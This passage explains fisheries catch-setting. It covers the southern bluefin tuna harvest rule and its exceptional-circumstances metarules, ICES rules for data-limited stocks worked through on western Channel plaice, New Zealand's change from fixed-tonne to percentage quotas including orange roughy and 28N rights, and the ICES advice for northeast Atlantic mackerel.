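Here c comes from the catch rate, k from the close-kin trend and g from gene tagging. Suppose the old TAC is 20,647 tonnes, the catch-rate index is 20% above its upper bound, breeding adults are growing at 5% a year and there are 2 million two-year-olds. Then c = 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, k = 1.25 × (0.05 − 0.001) = 0.06 and g = 1. The formula gives about 25,600 tonnes, and the cap reduces that to 23,647.

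If there were only 800,000 two-year-olds, g would be 0.8 to the power 1.5, or 0.72, and the TAC would fall to about 18,300 tonnes even though the other two signals were good. The rule deliberately responds more strongly to low gene-tagging estimates than to high ones. An estimate 20% below the lower bound cuts the TAC by 28%, while one 20% above the upper bound raises it by only 5%.

As the adult stock reaches the target, the factors 0.9 and 1.25 drop to 0.005 and 0.05, which steadies catches. After that, the TAC can fall sharply only if young fish are scarce or the adult stock falls back below the target.

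### Catches and recovery

Scientists still carry out a full stock assessment every three years, but it does not feed into the rule. They use it to check whether the stock is rebuilding.

| Year of estimate | Spawning stock, % of original | TAC (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 5 | 9,449 for 2010–2011 |
| 2020 | about 20 | 17,647 for 2021–2023 |
| 2023 | 23 (range 21–29) | 20,647 for 2024–2026 |
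| 2026 | 28 (range 21–37) | 23,647 for 2027–2029 |

The CCSBT agreed on the latest TAC in 2026 and now expects to reach the 30% target by 2028, seven years early. Its 2026 assessment estimates that the stock is at 99% of the level that would produce MSY (range 63% to 159%) and that fishing mortality is at 55% of F_MSY.

Some of the apparent recovery may come from changes in the estimates. In 2019 the commission was still using an estimate of about 13%, and a rise to 20% by 2020 is fast for such a long-lived fish. The rule also did not cause all of the recovery, because members had already negotiated the large cuts of 2006 and 2009. Since 2012 the TAC has risen or stayed the same from one block to the next, so members have never had to accept a cut from the rule, which is when a government would be most tempted to abandon it.

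### Exceptional circumstances

Like South Africa's managers, the members can override their rule in exceptional circumstances. CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* sets out when and how they may do so. Every year the scientific committee checks for such circumstances, which include:

- a catch rate or gene-tagging estimate outside the 95% range of the projections used to test the rule
- important new knowledge about the stock
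- missing data that make the calculation impossible
- catches above the TAC, or a substantial change in how the fleets fish.

Every three years the committee also checks whether the latest assessment falls outside the simulated range. It may consider only evidence presented and reviewed at its own meeting. If it finds exceptional circumstances, it judges how serious they are and advises the commission, which makes the decision. If the danger is that the TAC is too high, the rule's figure becomes an upper bound under the guidelines, and an urgent new assessment determines the size of the cut.

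The document does not allow the clause to be used for "tinkering". Under the metarules, the TAC set by the rule stays in place unless scientists find a kind of evidence described in advance. If members instead renegotiate the TAC every year, any of them can reopen it for any reason, and a deadlock leaves no TAC, as happened from 1998 to 2003.

In 2012 the aerial survey counted very few young fish, a result on the edge of the tested range. The committee left the TAC unchanged because simulations had shown that the Bali Procedure could cope with several poor years of young fish, and it asked for further analysis. In 2026 the committee declared exceptional circumstances because the longline catch rate for 2025 was so high. It again left its advice unchanged, judging the risk to the stock to be low because the catch rate had been rising. No finding has yet led it to recommend a different TAC.

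The commission can also depart from the rule without the scientists first finding exceptional circumstances. The resolution drafted for the new procedure in 2019 requires members to follow the rule's output unless they decide otherwise based on information that the rule does not include.

### National shares

The rule produces only the total. A separate resolution divides it among the members by percentage, so a larger TAC raises every member's limit.

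The largest change in the shares came before the rule existed. In 2006, after admitting overfishing, Japan accepted a limit of 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, down from 6,065, according to The Japan Times' *Tuna shortage to hit next year* (2006). Australia kept its 5,265 tonnes. By 2018 each country had an allocation of 6,165 tonnes, although Japan gives 48 tonnes of its share to Indonesia and South Africa.

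Since then the members have argued over smaller amounts. Indonesia exceeded its allocation by 457 tonnes in 2019 and 2020 and is making up for it over five years, according to a CCSBT compliance paper (2025). Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025) reports that the members did not dispute the proposed increase of 3,000 tonnes in 2025 but could not agree on Indonesia's bid for a larger share. Under the percentages then in force, Japan and Australia would each gain roughly 1,070 tonnes from the increase and Indonesia about 170. In 2026 the members agreed on allocations for 2027–2029 and amended the resolution.

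### What the members still negotiate

INFOFISH's *How harvest strategies are revolutionising fisheries* (2024) says that rules like these reduce the need for contentious yearly negotiations. The record since 2012 supports that claim for the size of the southern bluefin TAC, but the members had to bargain over the rule itself.

In 2011 the scientists gave the commission 12 versions of the Bali Procedure. They differed in the deadline for rebuilding (2030 or 2035), the cap on TAC changes (3,000 or 5,000 tonnes) and how much the TAC could rise in the first three years. The CCSBT paper that presented them listed the TAC each version would give for 2012–2014, from 9,449 to 12,449 tonnes, so the members could see how each would affect their own boats. The members settled on a gradual rise, to 10,449 tonnes in 2012, 10,949 in 2013 and up to 12,449 in 2014.

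The members reconsidered the target while developing the Cape Town Procedure, and asked for early tests of 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% of the original biomass. With a 2035 deadline, the 40% target required large cuts in the TAC. The 25% target allowed catches to rise steeply but then required them to fall again. Scientists therefore concentrated on 30% by 2035 and 35% by 2040, and in 2019 the commission chose the 30% target. The choice depended not only on biology but also on how much catch the members were willing to give up and how soon.

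The choice of simulated populations is just as political. In the late 1990s, some assessments allowed for unreported catches and others used only official figures, and the subject was so sensitive that the scientific committee could not agree on a scenario. Simulations that left out unreported catches would have tested the rules on a history that many members did not believe. According to the CCSBT, the Cape Town Procedure's models include plausible levels of illegal and unreported catch.

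Members also decide how much to spend on data. When they ended the aerial survey, they had to give up a working rule that depended on it. They will review the Cape Town Procedure in 2027 and have asked the scientists for options that include smaller surveys and less frequent sampling.

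## Data-poor stocks: adjusting catch without an estimate of the total

The rule for southern bluefin tuna multiplies the previous TAC by factors that depend on a few indicators. Scientists could test it on models fitted to decades of catches, tags and genetic samples. Most stocks have far less data. According to Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*, about 60% of the more than 260 stocks on which ICES advises are data-limited. For many of them, nobody can say how many tonnes of fish there are. Managers still need a catch figure, so ICES usually adjusts the previous one.

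ICES's *Introduction to the advice on fishing opportunities 2022* (2022) sorts stocks into six categories by how much scientists know about them. The table follows the summary in Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues' *Exploring a relative harvest rate strategy for moderately data-limited fisheries management* (2022).

| Category | What scientists have | Usual basis for the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full assessment and forecast | Model estimates of B and F |
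| 2 | Assessment whose results they treat only qualitatively | Model forecast |
| 3 | Index of abundance, catches and often fish lengths | Simple rules that use the index directly |
| 4 | Norway lobster stocks with some information on abundance | Cautious harvest rate applied to a recent survey |
| 5 | Landings only, or a short series of catches | Recent advice, kept or reduced |
| 6 | Negligible landings or unreliable catches | Recent advice, kept or reduced |

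Some category 3 stocks have enough data to run a model, but scientists reject the model if the data series is too short, the stock has changed too little to show how it responds to fishing, or the margin of error is unacceptably wide.

### The 2-over-3 rule

Until 2021 the standard method for category 3 stocks was the "2 over 3" rule. Scientists divided the average index of the latest two years by the average of the three years before, then multiplied the last advised catch by the result. If the index averaged 10 kg per hour in the earlier years and 9 in the later ones, the advised catch fell by 10%.

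ICES added two adjustments. An "uncertainty cap" limited any change to 20%, up or down. A "precautionary buffer" cut the advice by 20% if a rough check suggested that F was above F_MSY or that biomass was below half of B_MSY. After one such cut, ICES could not consider another for three years.

The check often missed stocks in bad condition. *Using a genetic algorithm to optimize a data-limited catch rule* (Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) drew on earlier ICES tests of a simple model that scientists used for this check. The model correctly identified 99% of the simulated stocks in good condition but only 42% of those in bad condition, so the cut would not have been applied to more than half of the stocks in bad condition.

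The rule also had no target. If overfishing had reduced a stock to a tenth of its original size and the stock then stayed there, the ratio was one and, unless the buffer applied, the advice did not change.

### The rfb rule

The replacement keeps the index trend and adds three more factors:

New advice = previous advice × r × f × b × m

- **r, the index trend**, is the 2-over-3 ratio.
- **f, the length factor**, is the mean length of the fish in the catch divided by a reference length. Heavy fishing kills fish before they can grow large, so a short mean length is a sign of heavy fishing.
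- **b, the biomass safeguard**, is the latest index value divided by a trigger, with a maximum of one. The trigger is normally 1.4 times the lowest index on record. Below it, b works like the slope of the hockey stick.
- **m, the precautionary multiplier**, is 0.95 for slow-growing species and 0.90 for somewhat faster ones. ICES sets it so that the stock has a 95% probability of staying above its biomass limit.

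The reference length comes from a simple growth model. Suppose fish die at a total rate Z and grow at a rate k towards a maximum length L∞, and the gear catches them from a length L_c upwards. Their mean length in the catch is then (k × L∞ + Z × L_c) / (k + Z). The rule uses F = M, where M is natural mortality, as a rough stand-in for F_MSY, and assumes M = 1.5k. Z, which is F + M, is then 3k, and the reference length is 0.25 × L∞ + 0.75 × L_c.

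The multiplier m does not shrink the catch forever, because f contains a target. With a steady index above the trigger, the advice stops changing when f × m equals one, which for m = 0.95 means a mean length about 5% above the reference.

The advice lasts two years. While b is one, the advice can rise by at most 20% or fall by at most 30%. Once the index drops below its trigger, these limits no longer apply, and the advice can fall by the full amount the formula gives.

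### Plaice in the western English Channel

*cat3advice* (Fischer, 2025), the guide to a software package for these rules, uses the catch advice for plaice in the western English Channel as a worked example. The previous advice, for 2022, was 1,742 tonnes.

| Factor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.81 kg per hour (2020–21) / 1.10 kg per hour (2017–19) | 0.74 |
| f | 319 mm / 344 mm | 0.93 |
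| b | Latest index of 1.03 is above the trigger of 0.39 | 1 |
| m | Value for a slow-growing species, chosen for illustration | 0.95 |

The reference length of 344 mm is 0.25 × 585 + 0.75 × 264. Multiplying the terms together gives 1,134 tonnes, a cut of 35%. The limit on change allows a cut of only 30%, so the advice for 2023 and 2024 was 1,219 tonnes a year. Without its precautionary buffer, the 2-over-3 rule would have given 1,287 tonnes, which the 20% cap on changes would have raised to 1,394.

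If the 2021 index had been 0.30 instead of 1.03, r would have been 0.41 and b 0.76. The formula would then have given about 480 tonnes, with no limit on the cut.

For stocks without reliable length data, ICES uses the rb rule, which drops f and sets m at 0.5. For the plaice, it gives 643 tonnes before the limit on change and 1,219 after it. Without f the rule has no target, so the multiplier cuts the catch again each time the rule is applied. A stock with a steady index would lose 30% of its advised catch every two years, and after five rounds the advice would be 17% of the original. Fischer describes the rule as a last resort. The cut grows as the data get worse, as it does with the larger sigmas for poorly known stocks in the United States.

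### Fixing a harvest rate instead

Multiplying the previous catch has drawbacks, as Fischer and colleagues explain in the 2022 paper. Advice can swing back and forth, and it responds slowly when the trend covers several years. They tested a rule that sets the catch directly from the index:

New advice = latest index × target harvest rate × b × m

The harvest rate here is the catch divided by the index, in tonnes per kg per hour. It does not measure the fraction of the stock caught, because nobody knows how many fish a given index value represents. That scale does not matter as long as it stays constant. If a survey always finds half as many fish as another would, the calculated harvest rate is twice as high, and the two errors cancel when scientists multiply the rate by the index. The errors do not cancel if the scale drifts, as it did for the trawlers' catch rate for northern cod.

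To choose the target, scientists average the harvest rates from past years in which the mean length of the catch was above the reference length. For the plaice, no year from 2014 to 2021 qualified, because the mean length never reached the reference of 344 mm. Fischer's guide lowers the reference to 330 mm only to demonstrate the calculation. If a fishery has overfished a stock for as long as records exist, none of the recorded harvest rates is a sustainable target.

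For the plaice, scientists therefore built 14 simulated populations and used seven of them to tune the rule. They set the target at 66% of the average past harvest rate and the trigger at 3.7 times the lowest index, well above the default of 1.4. The index averaged 0.72 in 2022 and 2023 and the new trigger was 1.04, so b was 0.69. The advice for 2025 and 2026 was 796 tonnes a year, 35% below the previous figure. In the simulations, the tuned rule gave higher long-term catches than the rfb rule it replaced.

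### Results in simulation

In the 2021 study, Fischer and colleagues tested the rules on simulated versions of 29 stocks, from slow-growing anglerfish to sandeel. Each stock went through one of two 100-year fishing histories. In the first, fishing stayed light for 75 years and then rose until the stock was badly depleted and still declining. In the second, fishing pressure varied at random. They then applied a rule for 50 years, with 500 runs for each stock and history.

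The 2-over-3 rule's results depended heavily on the fishing history. After the steep rise in fishing, it left stocks at or below B_MSY, with a generally high risk of falling below the limit. The rfb rule gave similar results after both histories. Without tuning, it often set catches lower than necessary, leaving pollack, for example, at about 1.5 times B_MSY. The untuned rfb rule did worse than the 2-over-3 rule for most stocks on a combined score for biomass, catch, risk and stability.

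The scientists tuned the rule with a genetic algorithm, which tries 100 versions at a time, keeps the best, and combines or slightly alters them to make the next 100. The tuned rule did better than the other two rules. More frequent advice did not help. For pollack, the best score with yearly advice was 20% worse than with advice every two years, partly because the score penalised changes in the catch.

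In slides on the work, Fischer reports that neither the 2-over-3 rule nor the untuned rfb rule kept the risk of a stock falling below its biomass limit within the 5% that ICES allows. Tuning the rfb rule to meet the 5% limit lowered the catch.

The rfb rule fails for fast-growing species, those with k of about 0.32 a year or more, such as herring, sardine and sandeel. Even after tuning, it produced low catches and a high risk of depletion. These stocks can change greatly within the five years that r covers, so the advice can be out of date.

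In the 2022 tests, the harvest-rate rule scored better than the equivalent rfb rule for almost every stock. With a multiplier of 0.5, it appeared safe for species with k up to 0.45, and ICES recommends it for species with k between 0.32 and 0.45. It could not always protect the fastest-growing species, for which Fischer and colleagues suggest considering other approaches, such as rules that leave a set amount of fish to breed.

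The target also has to be accurate. In a simplified version of the rule, whiting gave more than 90% of MSY at any harvest rate between 0.2 and 0.6 of the biomass, while one species of anglerfish did so only at rates below 0.15. A target that is too high quickly leads to overfishing.

Applying the rfb rule to real stocks has exposed other weaknesses. For sole off the Iberian coast, the rule cut the advice by 36% in 2021 and 35% in 2023, although other length-based methods suggested that fishing was sustainable. Amaro and colleagues report simulations in which the default rule cut the advised catch to about 60% of MSY and still failed the risk standard in the early years, even though the simulated stock started at B_MSY. For ling, the advice varied significantly with the region the growth figures came from.

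In *Risk equivalence in data-limited and data-rich fisheries management*, Fischer, De Oliveira and colleagues found that rules that adjust catch without an estimate of the total put plaice, cod and herring at no more risk than a full assessment would. The generic rules gave lower catches, but tuning them to each stock removed most of the difference.

### The starting catch

The rfb formula raises or lowers the previous catch advice by a percentage, without using the size of the stock or a sustainable catch in tonnes. Each new figure therefore still depends on the first one.

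If that first figure is twice what the stock can support, the limits on change slow the correction. Under the old 20% cap, three maximum cuts in a row would bring the advice down to 51% of its starting level, and under the rfb limit, two would bring it to 49%. Each advised catch applies for two years, and the indicators may lead to smaller cuts.

Suppose a stock has settled at a low level, and managers would have to halve the catch to let it rebuild. If the index is steady, the mean length is 10% below the reference and m is 0.95, the rfb rule cuts the advice by 14.5% each time. Halving the advised catch takes five rounds, or roughly a decade, even if f stays at 0.9. The length signal is also slow, because the fish in today's catch grew up under past fishing pressure. In one simulation that Amaro and colleagues describe, a length-based estimate of F fitted best when scientists shifted it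 by six years.

The plaice advice shows another way the starting figure matters. ICES advised a catch of 3,648 tonnes for 2019 and cut that by 52% over the next three years. But boats caught less than the advised amount every year from 2018 to 2022, so much of the cut only reduced the unused part of the advised catch. ICES guidelines allow scientists to start from the average of recent catches when these differ greatly from the advice. This average is closer to what boats actually take, but it doesn't show whether the stock can support that catch.

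A harvest-rate rule avoids most of this inertia because the previous advice matters only through the limits on change, but its target still depends on history. Both kinds of rule therefore need outside evidence of what is sustainable. The reference length provides that evidence, but it is only as reliable as its assumptions about growth and natural death.

### Catch history alone

Stocks in categories 5 and 6 have no reliable index. Their catches can fall because there are fewer fish or because boats fish less, and the catch record does not distinguish the two. By default, ICES cuts the advised catch by 20% every three years and keeps it constant in between. After five cuts it is about a third of the original. Amaro and colleagues point out that this rule may be too slow for an overfished stock and needlessly strict for a healthy one. The rule also never allows the catch to rise, however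 well the stock is doing.

Scientists at the ICES workshop have proposed a rule that uses fish lengths as well as catches. The stock has probably grown if catches are rising and the fish are not getting shorter, and it has probably shrunk if catches are falling and the fish are not getting longer. The rule raises the advised catch by 10% when catch or mean length is rising and neither is falling, and cuts it by 20% when either is falling. If the mean length is more than 10% above or below the reference length, that alone decides whether the advised catch goes up or down.

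The proposal also caps the first catch advice at the 40th percentile of past catches, the level that catches stayed at or below in 40% of years. In simulations of the same 29 stocks, the long-term risk of falling below the biomass limit was about 5% for stocks that began above half of B_MSY and higher for more depleted ones. For turbot and herring, the risk fell sooner and further than under the present method, while for anglerfish and pollack the two methods performed about equally.

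Tests on real data were less encouraging. The rule calculates each trend from three years of data, and the slope of a line fitted to three equally spaced points depends only on the first and the last. One odd year can therefore reverse the advice. Using five years lowered the risk but also the catch. Some length samples also covered only part of the stock's area or only some types of gear.

The workshop did not recommend immediate adoption, and 2027 is the earliest likely date. If ICES adopts the rule, fleets will have a reason to help collect length data, because good samples could move a stock out of the categories in which the advice can only stay the same or fall.

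## New Zealand: quotas as tonnes and quotas as percentages

An ICES rule can cut the advised catch for a poorly known stock by 30% in a single step. How that cut affects each fisher depends on how quotas are defined. If each quota is a percentage of the total, as it is for the countries that fish southern bluefin tuna, every holder's catch shrinks with the total. If it is a fixed number of tonnes, somebody has to buy tonnes from the holders or take them away. New Zealand began with tonnes in 1986 and changed to percentages in 1990, after scientists sharply lowered their estimates of the stock of orange roughy, a valuable deep-water fish.

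### Fixed tonnes

On 1 October 1986 New Zealand introduced the Quota Management System for most of its fisheries. The government set a TAC for each stock and issued individual transferable quotas, permanent rights to catch a stated weight of a species in a given area every year. Holders could sell, lease or mortgage them. Deep-water quotas went to nine companies that had already invested in that fishery. Inshore fishers received quotas based on their average catch in the best two of three recent years.

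For the overfished inshore stocks, these catch histories added up to far more than the new TACs. Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*, report that the government paid NZ$42.4 million to buy back 15,700 tonnes of quota and cut other holdings by 9,500 tonnes without payment.

The government also took on the risk of later revisions to the totals. According to option4, a group that campaigns for recreational fishers, the 1986 law gave the government two ways to lower a total. It could buy quota from holders, or cut all holdings in proportion and pay the holders fair market value. If a total rose, the government could sell the extra tonnes.

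Officials expected to sell quota more often than buy it, because they thought the first TACs were conservative. In the first three years the government collected NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota. Most of that came from hoki, a white fish whose TAC the government had raised from 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes, partly because of one acoustic survey. Scientists later found that the survey had grossly overestimated the stock. Early plans included a fund to save the proceeds for future buybacks, but the government never created it and spent the money on other things.

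### Orange roughy

Commercial fishing for orange roughy began in 1979, mainly on the Chatham Rise, an undersea ridge east of the South Island. The fish gather in dense schools, and in some places a single tow caught more than 50 tonnes. Annala, Clark and colleagues trace how the official estimates changed.

Scientists at first calculated the sustainable yield as 0.5 × M × B0, where M is the natural death rate and B0 is the unfished biomass. Nobody had yet studied the age of the fish, so they assumed M was 0.10. This seemed cautious, because 0.2 was common for species in shallower water. In 1987 they estimated B0 at 935,000 tonnes, which gave a yield of 46,750 tonnes a year.

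Both inputs turned out to be too high. In 1988 scientists changed how they calculated biomass from trawl surveys, and their estimate of B0 fell to 407,000 tonnes. Then the first ageing studies showed that the fish grew and matured slowly, and scientists halved M to 0.05. Later work put the age at maturity at about 30 years and the maximum age above 100. With the 1989 figures, the original formula would have given about 9,700 tonnes, a fifth of the 1987 yield. By then they had changed to a method based on the fish still in the sea, which gave 8,000 tonnes.

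| Assessment | Unfished stock (tonnes) | Stock remaining | Yield estimate (tonnes) | Catch limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 935,000 | not estimated | 46,750 | 38,065 |
| 1988 | 407,000 | 24% | 20,350 | 38,065 |
| 1989 | 389,000 | 33% | 8,000 | 38,300 |
| 1991 | 383,000 | 10% | 2,200 | 23,787 |
| 1995 | 416,000 | 14% | 3,700 | 8,000 |

*Chatham Rise orange roughy. From 1989 the yield is the catch that the remaining stock could support in one year. The first three assessments nominally covered a larger area.*

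The catch limit did not fall until 1990, by which time it was about six times the estimated yield. Mace and Sissenwine put the cost of buying back enough orange roughy quota at NZ$60 million to NZ$150 million. In 1988–89 the government avoided paying by moving some holders' quota from the Chatham Rise to the Challenger Plateau. Within three years it had to cut the Challenger limit from 12,000 to 1,900 tonnes.

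### A total revised from 10,000 to 6,000 tonnes

The three fleets from the first section, which hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the quota, show the difference between the two systems. Suppose scientists cut the total from 10,000 to 6,000 tonnes and quota is worth NZ$3,000 a tonne, about the average the New Zealand government received for orange roughy quota.

| | Before the revision | After, with fixed tonnes | After, with percentages |
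|---|---|---|---|
| Northern fleet | 5,000 t | 3,000 t and NZ$6.0 million | 3,000 t |
| Southern fleet | 3,000 t | 1,800 t and NZ$3.6 million | 1,800 t |
| Island fleet | 2,000 t | 1,200 t and NZ$2.4 million | 1,200 t |
| Government | | Pays NZ$12.0 million | Pays nothing |

The fleets catch the same amount under both systems, but taxpayers bear the NZ$12 million loss under fixed tonnes, while the fleets bear it under percentages. If scientists later raise the total back to 10,000 tonnes, the government can recover its money under fixed tonnes by selling the extra 4,000 tonnes, whereas under percentages the fleets get those tonnes free.

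A government that guarantees fixed tonnes would break even over time if estimates were too high as often as they were too low. Evidence from Edgar and colleagues suggests that assessments of overfished stocks tend to be too high, so the government would have to buy quota more often than it sold it. It may also refuse to pay, in which case the total stays at 10,000 tonnes and the fleets may catch two-thirds more than the new estimate allows.

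After the first buyback, the New Zealand government never bought quota to lower a total allowable catch (TAC) during the fixed-tonnage years. In 1989 scientists estimated a constant sustainable yield for 110 stocks, and for 82 of them it was less than 90% of the TAC.

### The change in 1990

In September 1989 the government and two industry bodies signed an agreement known as the Accord, and the new law took effect on 1 April 1990. Each quota became a proportion of the year's total. Holders would take cuts without compensation at market value and receive increases free. *Te Ohu Kai Moana Trustee Ltd v The Attorney-General* (Boldt, 2025), a High Court judgment that recounts this history, includes a former official's recollection that the cost of the orange roughy cuts might have reached hundreds of millions of dollars and that ministers were unwilling to pay it.

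The industry received smaller compensation in return. Quota holders paid the government an annual fee, the resource rental, which totalled about NZ$20 million. The government froze the rates for five years and promised to pay the money back to holders whose catch was cut. But orange roughy, hoki and squid, the species most likely to need large cuts, also produced most of the rentals, so larger cuts left less money for compensation. When the payments fell short of expectations, the industry sued for NZ$150 million and later settled out of court.

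### 28N rights

The 1986 buyback left the government with a second obligation. option4's *A Brief History of "28N Rights"* (2006) explains that the government bought inshore quota in two rounds. In the second, it offered 80% of the first-round price and warned that it would make cuts without compensation if too few fishers sold. Those who refused to sell lost part of their catch history, but section 28N of the fisheries law entitled them to get those tonnes back for free when the total for that stock rose. Fishers acquired about 5,000 tonnes of these rights.

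Until 1990, 28N rights took nothing from other quota holders, because the government met them from new quota that it could otherwise have sold. Now that quotas are percentages of the total, the government has no new quota to give away. If a total rises, the holders of 28N rights still come first, and their extra share comes out of everyone else's.

In the example, suppose the island fleet also holds 1,000 tonnes of 28N rights, and the total falls from 10,000 tonnes to 6,000 and then rises back to 10,000. The first 1,000 tonnes of the increase go to the island fleet, and all three fleets share the other 3,000 in proportion to their new holdings.

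| | Share before | Share after | Catch before | Catch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern fleet | 50% | 42.9% | 5,000 t | 4,286 t |
| Southern fleet | 30% | 25.7% | 3,000 t | 2,571 t |
| Island fleet | 20% | 31.4% | 2,000 t | 3,143 t |

The total is the same as at the start, but the northern and southern fleets have permanently lost a seventh of their shares. If the total had stayed at 10,000 tonnes, they would have lost nothing. Boldt calls this effect "random and capricious" and gives a more extreme example. If there are 60 tonnes of 28N rights and the total falls from 100 tonnes to 20 and then recovers, the original holders keep only a quarter of their shares.

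By October 2004 about 3,000 tonnes of rights were still outstanding, nearly half of them in two snapper stocks off the North Island. option4 lists no orange roughy rights. The rights cannot be transferred, and a holder loses them if it sells all its quota in the stock.

Māori, New Zealand's indigenous people, have lost quota in this way. In 1989 the government agreed to transfer 10% of existing quota to them, and in 1992 the transfer became part of a final settlement of their claims to commercial fishing rights under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi. Wells, then a policy analyst at the Māori fisheries trust Te Ohu Kaimoana, estimated that iwi (tribes) had lost quota worth about NZ$14 million because of 28N rights. When the government considered raising the limit for one of the two snapper stocks in 2024, Te Ohu Kaimoana calculated that Māori would lose 20% to 29% of their settlement quota in that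 stock, depending on the size of the increase.

The trust sued, and in March 2025 Boldt ruled that taking settlement quota without redress breached the settlement. He left the 28N rights in force and left the government and Māori to negotiate the redress. *A Breach of the Fisheries Settlement* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the government has appealed.

### Accepting lower estimates

Holders who receive market value for a cut have little financial reason to dispute a lower estimate. They also gain nothing when the stock grows, because their tonnage stays the same. Under percentages, holders lose income at once if they accept a lower estimate, but their quota becomes more valuable if the stock recovers. Supporters of the change expected the second effect to be stronger. Wells, for example, writes that proportional shares gave holders better incentives to look after stocks in the long term.

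The early evidence was discouraging. After quotas became percentages, the government agreed to cut the Chatham Rise limit by 5,000 tonnes a year until it reached a sustainable level, which scientists put at 7,000 to 9,000 tonnes in 1991. The scientists also warned that the stock was more likely to collapse than they had thought and that the cuts needed to be faster. The industry opposed the cuts and the government postponed them, though it eventually brought the limit down to 8,000 tonnes by 1994–95. With percentage quotas, the government no longer had to pay for buybacks, but ministers still had to overrule quota holders to lower the limit.

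Quota holders have sometimes limited their own catch before a minister did. In 2018–19 the owners of hoki quota agreed to leave part of their entitlement uncaught, a practice called shelving, and the minister cut the limit a year later. Concern for the stock may not be the only motive. As Wells points out, shelving leaves the official limit unchanged, so there is no later increase to trigger 28N rights.

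The state of the orange roughy stock is still in dispute. Scientists estimated in 2020 that the stock on the eastern and southern Chatham Rise was within its target range of 30% to 50% of unfished biomass. They rejected that assessment in 2023 because acoustic surveys did not show the predicted recovery. An industry statement that year, Scoop's *Orange roughy out of sight but top of mind*, called the stock healthy but proposed cutting its catch limit by 38%, from 5,970 to 3,700 tonnes. The actual cut was 53%, according to the industry body Seafood New Zealand.

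Dunn, Datta and Doonan (2025), in *Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025*, then put the stock at only 8% to 18% of its unfished size. They estimated the unfished size at 350,000 to 440,000 tonnes, close to the 1988 figure, but the two kinds of echosounder used in the surveys now give different trends. The fishery has also existed for only about one orange roughy generation, so nobody knows the stock's average productivity. For 2025–26 the minister lowered the commercial limit for the whole management area from 4,752 to 2,321 tonnes (Ministry for Primary Industries, *Review of sustainability measures for orange roughy (ORH 3B) and blue mackerel*, 2025). The voluntary limit for the eastern and southern Chatham Rise fell from 2,755 to 324 tonnes.

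The industry's 2023 proposal suggests that holders of percentage quotas will accept some reduction, though less than the later assessment called for. The two systems are hard to compare fairly because New Zealand used fixed tonnes for only three and a half years, and holders never experienced a compensated cut after the first buyback. Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Moving beyond panaceas in fisheries governance* (Young, Webster and colleagues, 2018) cites cases in which powerful quota holders lobbied for limits above the scientific advice to protect the value of their quota. World Ocean Review's *Classic approaches to fisheries management* reports that 14% of stocks under rights-based management are depleted, compared with 28% of others. Rights-based management includes several kinds of fishing right, and the comparison does not show that the rights caused the difference.

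### Objections to catch history

Percentages preserve whatever division existed when the system began. In New Zealand that division came mostly from catches in the early 1980s, so the fishers who had taken the most from overfished stocks received the largest shares. Mace and Sissenwine think fishers inflated their catch records in anticipation of quotas. For snapper, the catch histories added up to 12,200 tonnes, while the catch in 1985–86 was 8,600. Some of the quota the government bought back would therefore probably never have been caught. About 1,400 of the 1,800 fishers who received an allocation appealed against it, and many won more quota.

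The method also excluded people with no recent catch record. The government had removed part-time fishers from the industry before 1986, and many of them were Māori. The resulting lawsuits stopped the government from adding new species to the system. According to Fisheries New Zealand, officials used the delay to design a method that gave less weight to past catches. The new method became law in 1996. Māori now receive 20% of the quota for each new species.

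Ownership has become concentrated too. The ten largest owners increased their holdings from 57% to 80% of all quota in the first two years. Quotas were still in tonnes then, so the cause was trading rather than the use of percentages. By law, no company could own more than 35% of a species' quota in one area or 20% overall. LegaSea (2020), a campaign group, put the share of the ten largest owners at 78%. Economists who favour tradable quotas see some concentration as a benefit, because efficient companies buy out less efficient ones and the sellers are paid. Young and colleagues reply that large owners with interests in several fisheries are protected from the decline of any one stock, while the coastal communities that depend on it have little political power.

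Starting from catch history at least gave New Zealand a division that most of the industry accepted, while the countries that fish for north-east Atlantic mackerel still have no accepted division.

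## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: scientific advice on the total without agreed shares

Unlike New Zealand's quota holders, who have fixed percentages and argue about the total, the governments that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have had no agreement on percentages that covers all of them since at least 2010. The stock migrates through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russian boats fish for it mainly in international waters. ICES advises on the total catch every autumn, but each government sets its own quota, and together the quotas exceed that advice.

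### From the assessment to the advice

ICES has a full assessment of mackerel, fitted to catches, tagged fish, a yearly trawl survey and an egg survey that takes place every three years. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), the advice for 2026, uses three reference points:

- **The limit** is 3.07 million tonnes of spawning fish, the smallest stock known to have produced good numbers of young.
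- **The trigger** is 4.12 million tonnes, which is the limit multiplied by exp(1.65 × 0.179). The 0.179 is the standard error of the biomass estimate on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate is exactly at the trigger, there is about a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit.
- **F_MSY** is 0.191, or roughly 17% of the fish a year.

The ICES slope from the first section applies when the stock is below the trigger. When the stock is below the limit, the catch must also be small enough to give it at least an even chance of being above the limit a year later. In 2025 ICES estimated the stock at 2.74 million tonnes, which was below the limit, so this condition applied.

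| Basis for the 2026 catch | Catch (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| F_MSY | 435,390 | 65% |
| F reduced in proportion to the stock | 299,010 | 57% |
| The same, with the condition for stocks below the limit (the advice) | 174,357 | 50% |
| No fishing | 0 | 39% |

The last condition cut the advised catch by 42% and lowered the risk by seven percentage points. At a catch of 299,010 tonnes, the stock forecast for 2027 was only 3.5% below the limit, and a forecast that much higher would have left the advice at 299,010 tonnes. ICES had to assume the numbers of two- and three-year-old fish, which made up more than 40% of the forecast stock.

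The scientists disagreed about that assumption. The Pelagic Advisory Council, through which industry and campaign groups advise the EU, reports that the stock's expert working group based the assumed number of young fish on the years from 2014 (PelAC 2026). The group that drafted the advice asked for the less productive years from 2017 to be used instead, under new guidelines for stocks below their limit. This change cut the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tonnes.

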